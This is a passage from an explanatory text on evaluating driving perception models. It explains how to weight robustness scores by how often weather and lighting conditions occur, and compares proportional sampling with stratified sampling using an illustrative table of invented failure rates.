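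*LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, sets the weather with whole profiles, although its simulator has separate controls for cloud, rain, road wetness, fog and the height of the sun. Its rainy-night profile sets rain to 35 and wetness to 80, so the road looks as wet as it should. An array that treated rain and wetness as separate factors would need a constraint to keep them consistent. Rainy nights make up 85 of the 859 driving sequences in the set that uses these profiles, but no profile has rain at sunset.

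### Weighting by use

Testers can replace such judgements with data on how often conditions occur. Write $w_\sigma$ for the share of use that takes place under configuration σ, and $r_\sigma$ for the robustness score. The failure rate in use is then

$$\sum_\sigma w_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)$$

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle on a finer scale. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and combines the network's robustness in each cell with how often inputs from that cell will occur in the application. This gives an estimated probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level.

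The weights are difficult to set because they must describe combinations. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives shares derived from real driving: about 84% by day, 9% at night and 7% at twilight, and 70% on dry roads, 25% on wet ones and 5% on snow or ice. It does not report how much of the night driving was on wet roads. If darkness and wetness were independent, night driving on wet roads would be 0.09 × 0.25, or 2.25%, of all driving. The published figures allow anything from 0% to 9%.

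The table shows how much this matters, using those shares with invented failure rates. "Not wet" includes snow and ice.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share if independent | Share if night roads are never wet | Share if night roads are always wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day or twilight, not wet | 3% | 68.25% | 66% | 75% |
| Day or twilight, wet | 7% | 22.75% | 25% | 16% |
| Night, not wet | 10% | 6.75% | 9% | 0% |
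| Night, wet | 50% | 2.25% | 0% | 9% |
| **All driving** | 17.5% (simple average) | 5.4% | 4.6% | 7.9% |

The simple average, which weights all four conditions equally, is more than twice as high as any of the weighted figures. But the weighted figure could be 4.6% or 7.9%, depending on a number that nobody reported. Assuming independence is especially risky for camera conditions, because motion blur and noise tend to occur in the dark. Multiplying their separate shares would underestimate how common dark, blurred and noisy images are.

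### Common failures or dangerous ones

One reason to weight combinations by how likely they are in operation is to save testing effort. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers who ignore how a system will be used are likely to waste their budget on unrealistic or very rare failures. Fixing those may hardly improve the system's reliability. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in operation.

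A test set that mirrors everyday use will contain few rare conditions. If a condition occurs on one journey in 10,000, then 1,000 test journeys chosen at random have a 90% chance of missing it, but a fleet that makes a million journeys will meet it about 100 times. The white truck against a bright sky, to which NIST attributes a fatal crash, was a rare combination of this kind. A covering array includes every listed pair in at least one test, however rare the pair is. The failure-rate formula also counts all failures equally, so a crash has the same weight as a misread parking sign unless the tester adds a measure of harm.

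The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the tester can choose tests in one way and average the results in another. Take the four conditions in the table, with the independent shares and 1,000 photographs:

| How the tester chooses photographs | Photographs of wet nights | Standard error, wet nights | Standard error, all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | about 22 | 11 points | 0.7 points |
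| 250 from each condition, then weighted | 250 | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |

Testing the conditions equally makes the estimate for wet nights over three times as precise and the estimate for all driving only slightly less precise. The tester can recalculate the failure rate for a rainier city by changing the weights given to the conditions, without running the network again.

This works when every configuration has a score. A short covering array leaves most configurations untested, so many of the weights have no score to multiply. The tester would have to use different arrays for different photographs, as with the relabelled arrays in the driving example, or apply the weights to *TESTIFAI*'s predictions.
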